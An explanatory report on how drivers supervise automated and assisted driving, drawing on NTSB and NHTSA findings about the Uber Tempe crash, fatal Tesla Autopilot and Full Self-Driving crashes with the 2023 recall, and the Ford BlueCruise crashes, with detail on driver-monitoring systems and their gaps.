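Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Uber's car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was meant to work. But when the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a closed course, using the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Leaving Volvo's system on would probably have prevented Herzberg's death, even with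 Vasquez looking at her phone.

The technical conflict was real but solvable. By December 2018 Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority. It could have kept the cars off public roads until it had done this work.

### Cabin video that managers rarely watched

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator in every car, so it already had a way to catch Vasquez's behaviour. It told the NTSB that managers made random spot-checks, but that these were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

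Managers made few checks, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, which should have worried them. Uber's disciplinary policy treated using a phone while driving as grounds for dismissal, but the company dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the others. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, and without a count of the checks that found nothing, it could not tell how common phone use was.

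Uber had 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe, or about 16 operators each. A supervisor could have watched ten minutes of video of each of their operators every week in less than three hours. Ten minutes of a trip is very likely enough to catch someone who looks down for a third of it.

After the crash, Uber installed cameras that detect when the person at the wheel has looked away for several seconds, sound a chime, and send a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The report may matter more than the chime. If a camera had warned Vasquez after five seconds, the limit in UN Regulation 171, she would already have been looking up, and the car would have hit Herzberg about one second later. But the camera would also have detected her 26.5-second glance on the previous lap, and a manager who received that report could have called her back to base more than 20 minutes before the crash.

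### One person's misconduct or a predictable result?

The case for blaming Vasquez is strong. Uber had given her three weeks of training, which covered the phone policy and included closed-course exercises with dummy pedestrians. The rule against using a phone at the wheel was also on posters near the operators' lounge. She put the phone within view before she set off and let the programme run for the whole trip. The NTSB called the 26.5-second glance "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction" and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

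The Tempe crash is also weak evidence that people are unable to keep watch, because Vasquez was often not trying to. Mackworth's subjects missed signals even when they were trying to see them.

However, the NTSB also called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had done too little to guard against it. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought those uneventful trips explained why she felt able to look away, and called the crash "predictable and avoidable". In *Death By Uber 4*, the psychologist Marc Green objects to naming her as the probable cause at all.

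I find it plausible but unproven that the operator grew complacent. Showing that she gradually stopped watching the road would require video of her earlier shifts, and there is no sign that Uber ever looked at any. She may instead have watched television from her first week alone in the car.

Uber knew that its operators used phones, because it had caught 18 of them. It also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, and it trained operators to expect this, but its software made no allowance for it. The company removed the second operator, disabled Volvo's automatic braking, and restricted its own system's braking in an emergency. It had a reason for each of these decisions, but not for neglecting to review video of its operators. Together, these choices left almost all responsibility for safety to one person whom nobody was checking.

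Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety plan for its operations and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for managing safety but had no experience doing so.

Selecting operators more carefully would probably not have prevented the crash. Vasquez had no points on her licence, no reportable crashes and no disciplinary record at Uber, which had given her a bonus for her work in late 2017. Based on the NTSB's account of her record, she would pass California's current driving-record checks for safety operators. Dismissing her would have removed one operator who used a phone, but Uber would still have had no reliable way to identify others who did the same.

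A trial organiser should plan for such misconduct. Among 254 operators, some will break an important rule, and a well-run trial should prevent that from killing anyone.

### What a trial organiser should be able to show

Uber had rules on paper for many of these things, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that they work in practice. An organiser should be able to produce:

- **A list of the prototype's known weaknesses, and what covers each one.** "The operator will deal with it" is an acceptable answer only if operators know about that particular weakness. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, not because the software had misclassified something. This is a poor instruction, because an operator cannot tell why the car isn't slowing for a pedestrian and should not wait to find out.
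- **A time budget for the route.** The organiser should work out how far away an operator can see a pedestrian at night, and use the reaction time of a slow operator, not an average one. If the time is too short, the car should go slower. At 25 mph, the police's 143 feet would leave 3.3 seconds to start braking instead of 1.1. Uber limited its cars to that speed when it resumed testing.
- **Emergency braking that stays on while the prototype drives.** It should be independent of the prototype's own software, and the organiser should have tested it with pedestrian dummies at the trial's top speed. Uber allowed its cars to go up to 45 mph, faster than Volvo's pedestrian braking was meant to handle.
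- **A record of every occasion on which the software held back or limited its brakes,** with the time at which the operator received an alert.
- **A log of all checks on operators, including those that found nothing wrong.**
- **A reason for using one operator, if there is only one.** Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance asked for a second person in the car above 25 mph, or evidence of enhanced training for a lone operator. When the NTSB reported in 2019, all six companies testing there used two people.
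- **A place for personal phones that the operator cannot reach while driving.** A ban is much easier to break when the phone is beside the wheel.
- **Someone outside the testing team who can stop the trial.** Uber later moved operational safety into a separate department and let any employee request a suspension of testing.

Uber's revised rules would need further work to pass all of these checks. They limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. Judging by the experiments on vigilance, two hours at a stretch is still too long. With two trained people in every car, Uber could have had them swap seats every 30 minutes at almost no extra cost.

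## Prompting customers to pay attention: the Tesla crashes

A customer has no colleague in the next seat and no manager reviewing video, so any reminder to watch the road has to come from the car. Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, combines adaptive cruise control with a steering function called Autosteer. For years, Tesla based these reminders on whether Autopilot detected the driver's hands on the wheel. The NTSB investigated three fatal crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which this check did not keep the driver watching the road.

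### How a car senses a hand on the wheel

While a motor is steering the car, a hand resting on the wheel adds a slight twisting force (torque) that a sensor in the steering can measure. Tesla told the NTSB that the weight of the driver's hands is often enough to register, though a very light touch may not be. In 2018 the car also treated using the turn signal or any button on the wheel as a sign that the driver was engaged, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

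If the car senses none of this for long enough, it starts a series of warnings. In a Tesla following another car on a divided highway at more than 45 mph, the 2018 sequence was:

1. After three minutes, a white light flashes on the instrument panel and a message asks the driver to apply light force to the wheel.
2. Fifteen seconds later, the car sounds an alert.
3. Ten seconds after that, it sounds another.
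4. Five seconds later, it sounds a continuous chime, turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane.

At 65 mph the car would travel almost four miles before it began to stop itself. The driver could reset the timer at any point by nudging the wheel, but three audible alerts within an hour disabled Autosteer until the driver switched the car off and on again.

A car that judges attention by torque on the steering wheel can be wrong in both directions. A driver who watches the road closely with a light grip may get a warning, while one who reads a phone with the other hand hanging from the wheel may not. The second error is the dangerous one, and it has occurred in real crashes. In 11 of the crashes that NHTSA was examining in 2022, the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall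 for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. Nine of the 11 cars gave no alert until the last minute before the collision, and four gave none at all. As far as the cars could measure, these drivers were doing what Tesla asked. This fits the Swedish test-track experiments, in which people who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who did not.

Faster prompts seem to help. The NTSB cites a NHTSA study in which drivers were more attentive when prompted after two seconds of disengagement than after seven, whereas Tesla's first warning came after minutes.

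### Williston: 25 seconds of contact in 37 minutes

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a divided highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off the roof and killed the car's driver. Autopilot did not slow the car, and the collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate. Tesla had not designed any of these systems to detect traffic crossing the car's path. NHTSA questioned about a dozen manufacturers, and none said its emergency braking could do this at the time.

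The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calculates that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla driver had less time than that to react, because a witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began to turn, and a truck waiting in a turning lane is not yet a hazard. But about 45 feet of the truck had crossed the car's path by the time of the impact. A driver at 74 mph who braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, could have started braking as late as 2.4 seconds before the impact and still stopped before reaching the truck.

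Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During those 37 minutes, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings, six of which escalated to a chime, but none reached the second, louder chime. He evidently responded to the warnings by touching the wheel for a few seconds and then letting go again, once for almost six minutes. If anything, he learned from the warnings to touch the wheel when the car chimed.

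His last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, nearly two minutes before the crash. The NTSB could not establish what he was doing after that. It found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, but could not rule it out because the crash had badly damaged his phone and one of his laptops.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the system let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use it in ways Tesla warned against. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use Autosteer only on limited-access roads, which this highway was not.

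Tesla changed the software that September. On a highway, the first warning now came after two or three minutes instead of up to five, and a driver who received three alerts lost Autosteer for an hour or until the next restart. NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

### Mountain View: a fault the driver knew about

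On 23 March 2018, a software engineer was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. As the car approached a left-hand exit, it steered out of its lane and into the gore, a triangle of pavement that separated the exit from the main road and ended at a concrete barrier.

The car began to steer left 5.9 seconds and about 560 feet before the impact. Two seconds later it lost track of the vehicle it had been following. Detecting nothing ahead, it accelerated from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set, and hit the barrier at 71. The driver did not brake or steer, and the car gave no warning because Tesla had not designed the collision avoidance systems to detect this type of object.

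A game was open on the driver's phone. The logs do not show whether he was holding the phone, but the game appears to need the player's attention and hands, and his data use in the last 11 minutes was typical of online play. He had played at about the same time on each of the other weekdays that week, with Autopilot on.

The driver had already told family and a friend that the car steered towards this barrier. Four days before the crash he texted the friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's records show two similar swerves in the previous month, apparently at the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds.

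So he was able to supervise the car at this spot and had good reason to. This matters for any company that relies on telling operators about a prototype's weaknesses, because knowing where a car goes wrong protects people only if they are looking when they get there.

The car had given him two visual warnings and one audible one earlier in the drive, but none in the last 15 minutes. In the final minute it detected no torque 43% of the time, but none of those lapses came near the three-minute limit.

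The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and the driver not responding because of distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. It named the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. Another car had crushed the crash cushion in front of the barrier 11 days earlier, and the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if California had repaired it.

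### Delray Beach: ten seconds on Autopilot

The third crash looked much like the first. Before sunrise on 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm driveway in Delray Beach, Florida, without stopping at the stop sign and began to cross the highway at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 drove under its trailer at 69 mph, killing the Tesla driver. The car's vision system did not consistently track the truck, and the radar never confirmed it. Tesla told the NTSB that the collision warning and emergency braking were not meant for crossing traffic or for high speeds.

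The driver had switched on Autosteer only 9.9 seconds before the impact. For the last 7.7 seconds the car detected no torque on the wheel. At that speed the first warning was due after about 25 seconds, so the driver received none. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports Tesla's explanation that eight seconds was "too short to trigger a warning under the circumstances".

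The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. This is plausible, but the driver would have had to react quickly. Security video shows the truck starting to cross about four seconds before the crash, after another car had passed it. By a rough calculation, a driver who braked hard after 1.5 seconds would have stopped short of the trailer, while one who took two seconds would have hit it at about 21 mph. A driver who saw the truck rolling towards the stop sign might have braked sooner.

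The NTSB again gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. The evidence for overreliance is thinner here than in the other cases. Ten seconds is too short for vigilance to fade, his phone records show no call or text, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. The NTSB relied partly on the lack of steering-wheel torque to infer that he had disengaged, although it considers torque a poor measure of attention. His failure to brake or steer is better evidence that he was not watching, but it does not explain why.

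| Crash | Time a watching driver had | Wait before the first warning |
|---|---|---|
| Williston | Up to 10.4 seconds | 1 to 5 minutes |
| Mountain View | 5.9 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Delray Beach | About 4 seconds | About 25 seconds |

Tesla substantially shortened the wait before a warning between the first crash and the last, but it was still several times too long. A timed warning can discourage long lapses, but only if it responds to where the driver is looking.

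### Who decides where the system may be used?

Both Florida crashes happened on roads with cross traffic, which Tesla's manual told drivers to avoid. After Williston, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict their systems to suitable roads and to find better ways of sensing whether a driver is engaged. The other five described what they were doing. Tesla had not formally replied by 2020, although it showed investigators how it had changed its warnings.

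Tesla said that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive, and pointed to the many warnings in its manual and on its screens. It told customers that it labelled Autosteer "Beta" to encourage more vigilance.

Tesla is right that the driver is responsible at Level 2. An attentive driver can use Autopilot on a road with driveways, just as they can use cruise control there. But the drivers in all three crashes were not paying attention. If drivers predictably stop watching, letting them choose the road means that the car will sometimes meet crossing trucks while nobody is watching. The NTSB thought this misuse so foreseeable that it called Autopilot "a system designed to fail". It also listed NHTSA among the contributing factors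 at Delray Beach, for not checking that manufacturers had built in limits on where such systems can be used.

### NHTSA measures how long hazards were visible

NHTSA returned to the question of driver attention after a series of Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported that, in the crashes with video, the drivers should have been able to see those vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the crash, too late to help.

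The investigation grew to cover 956 reported crashes from 2018 to August 2023, according to InsideEVs. NHTSA's final analysis, in 2024, considered 211 of them. Thirteen were fatal, and they killed 14 people and injured 49. From a detailed review of 143 crashes, NHTSA had enough data in 109 to measure how long an engaged driver could have seen the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
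|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 seconds | 50 | 46% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| More than 10 seconds | 19 | 17% |

A driver at 70 mph with an average takeover time needs about five seconds to stop for a stationary van. So in more than half of these crashes, an ordinary driver who was looking would probably have stopped or at least slowed considerably. The 19 cases of more than ten seconds are hard to explain as anything but a long lapse in attention.

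These figures can't show how often drivers stop watching, because they leave out drivers who saw the hazard and braked. They do show that silent failures at the last instant were only part of the problem. NHTSA had said in 2017 that drivers usually have less than three seconds before a crash to detect the hazard and react.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design was insufficient to keep drivers engaged. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do, and said the gap had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

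### The recall of December 2023

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, before the investigation closed. It covered every model with any version of Autopilot. In the filing, Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla agreed to add warnings and alerts, though it did not accept NHTSA's view that inadequate monitoring had led to the crashes (Electrek, 2024).

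Tesla sent the remedy to the cars as a software update. According to the recall notice, the update would add more prominent visual alerts, further checks when a driver switched on Autosteer or used it away from controlled-access highways, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. The update did not confine Autosteer to those highways, although the NTSB had asked for this in 2017.

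By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit reach so many cars. But the figure measures only installation, and soon after the update's release NHTSA doubted whether it worked.

In April 2024, as it closed the main investigation, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy. It had three concerns:

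- Tesla had reported at least 20 crashes of cars that already had the update.
- Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and the driver could reverse it.
- In NHTSA's own tests with the cabin camera covered, the warnings began no sooner after the update than before, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported.

The 20 crashes alone don't show whether crashes had become rarer, because two million cars drive a great many miles in a few months and the number of those miles driven on Autopilot is unknown. The camera test is more informative. It suggests that drivers who covered the lens, by accident or on purpose, got the old warning times again, but it does not show that the update did nothing in cars whose cameras had a clear view.

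NHTSA then asked Tesla to explain how and why it had developed the fix, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. There is no sign that NHTSA has closed the inquiry, which began more than two and a half years ago, or decided whether the largest remedy for driver inattention in American cars is adequate.

### Full Self-Driving and the cabin camera

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is also Level 2. Unlike basic Autopilot, it turns at junctions and drives through towns, so its supervisor has to watch for pedestrians, traffic lights and oncoming cars as well as the lane ahead.

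Tesla began using the cabin camera to check drivers' attention in 2021. In 2024 it made the camera the main check in Full Self-Driving, so drivers no longer had to keep touching the wheel as long as the camera could detect that they were looking ahead. Gaze indicates attention more directly than torque on the steering wheel does, but the change removed the requirement that kept a hand ready to steer.

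Software determines how strictly the camera monitors drivers, and Tesla can change that software overnight. In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the latest version would let drivers text at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. It is also incompatible with continuous supervision, because even in light traffic a driver reading a message cannot catch a failure that the car gives no warning of. In Europe, by contrast, Tesla has made the camera's warnings come earlier.

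A test of the monitoring therefore applies only to the software version tested. A fleet manager would need to repeat it after each update.

### Fog, glare and red lights

NHTSA has two open investigations of how Full Self-Driving behaves on the road. The older one, mentioned earlier, concerns missing alerts in poor visibility. It began in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to Electrek's *Fatal Tesla crash with Full-Self-Driving (Supervised) triggers NHTSA investigation*.

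By March 2026 there were nine crashes, and NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. In these crashes, the system either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or did not alert the driver in time. Tesla had developed an update for the problem, but NHTSA judged that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling may have led it to under-report such crashes.

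Fog makes supervision hard because it obscures the road for the car's cameras and the driver at the same time. The driver can see the fog and could take over without waiting for an alert, but the car's steady progress suggests that its cameras can still detect what is ahead.

The other investigation, which NHTSA opened late in 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. According to *A Tesla on autopilot just killed a woman* (Condon, 2026), it started with 58 incidents, including more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. A supervisor approaching a red light faces the wait-and-see problem described earlier.

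NHTSA closed a separate investigation into Teslas that braked suddenly for no visible reason, saying the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low.

### Batavia: what Tesla disclosed and what it redacted

On 25 March 2026, a Tesla Model Y turning left at an intersection in Batavia, Illinois, collided with an oncoming pickup truck. Maggie Espinosa, a 37-year-old teacher in the front passenger seat, died of her injuries. The public police account did not mention driver assistance. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* revealed that it was in use by matching the crash to a report Tesla had filed under the Standing General Order, NHTSA's rule for reporting crashes that involve automation.

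| Subject | What Tesla's filing contains |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance | "Verified Engaged" |
| The car's movement | Turning left at an intersection at 24 mph |
| The collision | The Tesla struck the front of the pickup |
| Evidence Tesla holds | Event data recorder, telematics and video |
| Account of what happened | Redacted |
| Software version | Redacted |
| Whether the road was within the system's approved operating area | Redacted |

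Tesla withheld the last three items as confidential business information.

The filing does not name Full Self-Driving. Electrek inferred that it was in use because basic Autopilot cannot turn left at an intersection. The inference is reasonable but not certain. The driver could have taken over and made the turn, since the reporting rule covers any crash in which the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The filing and the police account match on the place, vehicle, month and type of collision, but not on the time. Tesla logged the crash at 12:54 UTC, which is 7:54 a.m. in Illinois, more than eight hours before the time police gave.

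Nothing public shows where the driver was looking, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether this was a lapse in supervision. A left turn across traffic leaves very little time to recover from a lapse. At 24 mph a car covers 35 feet a second, roughly three lane widths, so a supervisor who waits to see whether the car will give way probably reacts too late. When Electrek reported the case, prosecutors were reviewing it and had not charged anyone.

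Redactions leave the public with the same problem in further filings, which Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported on in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. A company may have a fair claim to keep its software details from competitors, but it is hard to see how knowing whether a driver touched the brake would help them.

### Katy: a driver who did act

The crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 is harder to classify. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The street ends at a junction where traffic has to turn right. The car went straight on, left the road and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

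The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that the driver had the software on but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

Unlike the drivers in the three earlier crashes, who should have acted and did not, this driver did something that seems to have caused the crash or made it far worse. A better attention monitor might not have helped, because he could have been looking straight ahead the whole time.

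It is not yet known why he pressed the accelerator. He may have meant to brake and pressed it by mistake. People who do this tend to press harder when the car fails to slow, which would explain why the pedal was at 100%. If so, it was a failed takeover, and supervision went wrong at the last of the five steps. He may equally have wanted to go faster, in which case the crash has little to do with supervision, except that he might have expected the car to handle the junction. It is also unclear from the preliminary finding whether the software was still steering, or whether the car did anything to resist full acceleration towards a house.

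Until the NTSB settles these points, anyone compiling cases would be safest recording Katy as a crash with the system engaged and overridden, and leaving it out of any count of drivers who failed to respond. Tesla, which did not immediately comment on the crash, is a party to the NTSB's investigation. At its usual pace, the NTSB is unlikely to determine the probable cause before mid-2027.

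## Checking a driver's eyes by camera: the Ford BlueCruise crashes

A camera pointed at the driver's face can detect whether the driver is looking at the road, which a torque sensor in the steering wheel cannot. Ford uses such a camera in BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, killing three people in total. Both cameras were working, and the monitoring system classified each driver as attentive in the last five seconds before the crash.

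### How a gaze becomes an alert

In the 2022 Mach-E, the camera sits on top of the steering column. Software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze from the eyes and head, then assigns it to a zone such as the windshield, instrument panel, central touchscreen, side windows or footwells. Only a gaze assigned to the windshield counts as looking at the road. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the bottom edge of the windshield.

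A timer starts when the driver's gaze leaves the windshield. The NTSB describes what happens next:

1. After five seconds, a warning appears on the instrument panel. The car also chimes, unless the driver is already looking at the panel.
2. A driver who was looking at the panel and doesn't look up hears the chime three seconds later.
3. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
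4. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

A 0.2-second glance at the windshield is normally enough to reset the timer. A driver could therefore look at the touchscreen for 4.8 seconds and at the road for 0.2 seconds, over and over, and spend 96% of the trip looking away without an alert. A glance this short is sometimes enough under UN Regulation 171 too.

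Ford designed the camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when the driver is steering by hand.

In hands-free mode, the camera is the car's only continuous check on the driver. Ford allows this mode at up to 80 mph and only on highways it has mapped and approved. The NTSB had wanted such restrictions since the Williston crash and credits Ford with building them in.

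### San Antonio: nine seconds to react

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mach-E from San Antonio towards Houston on Interstate 10, following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane ahead. Its driver's blood alcohol was roughly four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda, and the Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

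The road was straight and lit, and the driver had a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres) away, or about 12 seconds at that speed. A car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would have needed about 80 metres to stop. That left the driver more than nine seconds to notice the Honda and react. Another driver ahead of the Ford had already changed lanes to avoid it.

The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The car's records show that it alerted him to look up 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before.

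When the second alert sounded, the Honda was in view about 270 metres ahead. The driver must have looked towards the road at least briefly, because the alert ended. But three seconds later he was looking at the touchscreen again. He hit the Honda even though the camera detected his distraction and the alert worked as Ford intended, with enough time left to stop.

### Why the car did not slow down

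Ford designed the Mach-E's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the Mach-E is traveling above 65 mph. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never detected the vehicle moving, so the rule doesn't cover a car that brakes to a stop while the Mach-E is following it.

Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but is prone to false alarms about stationary ones, so the 65 mph rule is a reasonable compromise in ordinary cruise control, where the driver is still steering. It is harder to defend in a hands-free system, because between 65 mph and the system's 80 mph limit, stopped vehicles are left to the driver and automatic emergency braking. The owner's manual did not mention the rule, so even a careful reader would not have known about this weakness.

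Automatic emergency braking was little help as a backup. It would brake only if the combined radar and camera data gave a hazard the highest confidence rating, five on a scale from zero to five. In the Philadelphia crash, the system first detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence rating of zero.

The Mach-E had done well in published tests of its emergency braking, but it had approached the stationary vehicle at no more than 25 mph in the American tests and no more than 50 mph in the European ones. The results were therefore little evidence of how it would perform at highway speed.

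From September 2029, a new federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including in the dark, and at least to begin braking at up to 90 mph. If a car that just meets the 62 mph requirement started braking at the same distance while travelling at 74 mph, the NTSB estimates that it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph. The NTSB cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash at 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% for one at 39 mph. The standard doesn't require any particular reduction in speed above 62 mph, but braking like this might have done more to save the Honda's driver than a better camera would have.

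### The San Antonio glances under two rules

The monitoring system recorded where the driver looked in the last five seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Duration | Effect on Ford's timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Touchscreen | 1.4 s | Running |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | Reset |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Touchscreen | 1.6 s | Running |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | Reset |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Touchscreen | 1.0 s | Running |
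| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | Reset |

Each of the driver's recorded looks at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the longest glance that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend. Each glance seems acceptable on its own, but in total he was looking away for four seconds out of five.

He had to be braking hard by about 2.4 seconds before impact to stop short of the Honda. His last glance at the road before that point lasted 0.4 seconds. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people watched brief clips of traffic. Only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and the viewers missed 57% of these hazards, although they were sudden and obvious. A driver who doesn't expect a stopped car on an open highway is in a similar position.

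The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for buyers, uses a stricter rule. To earn its top ratings, a car must alert the driver after a single look away of three seconds. It must also detect when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count, so none of the three glances in the table would have reset it.

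The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It adds the four seconds in the table to the two long looks away that triggered Ford's alerts, each of which lasted at least five seconds and possibly eight. This slightly overstates the total, because the first alert came 29 seconds before the crash, so most of the look that triggered it fell outside the 30-second period. Counting only the time within that period, he looked away for at least 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches Euro NCAP's limit.

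Whether that limit would have produced a useful warning is less clear. If he looked at the road for less than two seconds at a time between the two long looks away, the count would have reached 10 between 14 and 8 seconds before impact. A longer look at the road would have restarted the count, which might then have reached 10 only in the last few seconds, or not at all. The three-second limit on a single look would have helped more reliably, because the second alert would have come two to five seconds earlier.

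Even an earlier alert might not have been enough, since the driver had just looked back at the screen after two alerts. A stricter system could disable hands-free driving after several alerts in a short time, much as Tesla disabled Autosteer after three within an hour.

### Philadelphia: a drunk driver at 72 mph

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia with hands-free BlueCruise on. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, where the speed limit was 45 mph, and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra both died. One was standing beside the cars, and the other was getting out of his.

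As in San Antonio, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The NTSB estimates that the woman's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though a blood test could not show how recently.

Although the road curved, a driver with an unobstructed view could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet away. The table shows how much time that distance allows before braking at three speeds, assuming the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

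| Speed | Time in view | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|
| 71 mph (just before the crash) | 5.0 s | 2.8 s |
| 65 mph | 5.5 s | 3.4 s |
| 45 mph (the limit) | 7.9 s | 6.5 s |

At 71 mph, a driver who took the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would barely have stopped in time. The real margin was probably smaller, because a car ahead of the Ford partly blocked the view until it swerved round the Elantra. At the speed limit, a sober driver would have had plenty of time to stop.

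The woman chose a speed that the car allowed. Ford offers cruise control that follows posted speed limits, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it. They can also set this cruise control to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, so it would still have allowed 65 mph in these roadworks. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB lists her speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of this speed control with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

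The camera system recorded the driver as looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash, and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But the only photograph it saved, taken two seconds before the crash, shows a dark rectangular object that looks like a phone in her left hand, at the edge of the picture.

Investigators could not examine the driver's phone, and the records show no call or text at the time of the crash. The NTSB therefore describes phone use as likely but unproven. Alcohol could also explain why a driver looking straight ahead did not respond, and a camera that detected only phones would have missed it.

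### Testing a phone held above the wheel

In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether Ford's camera system could classify a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road. They used a parked 2022 Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, and Ford made the monitoring system behave as if BlueCruise were on. A volunteer sat in the same position as the Philadelphia driver and held a phone at the top of the steering wheel in two orientations. Investigators asked him to look at the phone and at several markers, and recorded how the system classified his gaze each time.

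| Where he looked | How the system classed it |
|---|---|
| Phone, held vertically | Windshield |
| Phone, held horizontally | Windshield |
| Top of the steering wheel, with no phone | Instrument panel |
| Markers low on the windshield | Windshield |
| Markers just below the windshield | Instrument panel, with one exception |

The system alternated between the two zones only when he held the phone horizontally and had to lean to see past it.

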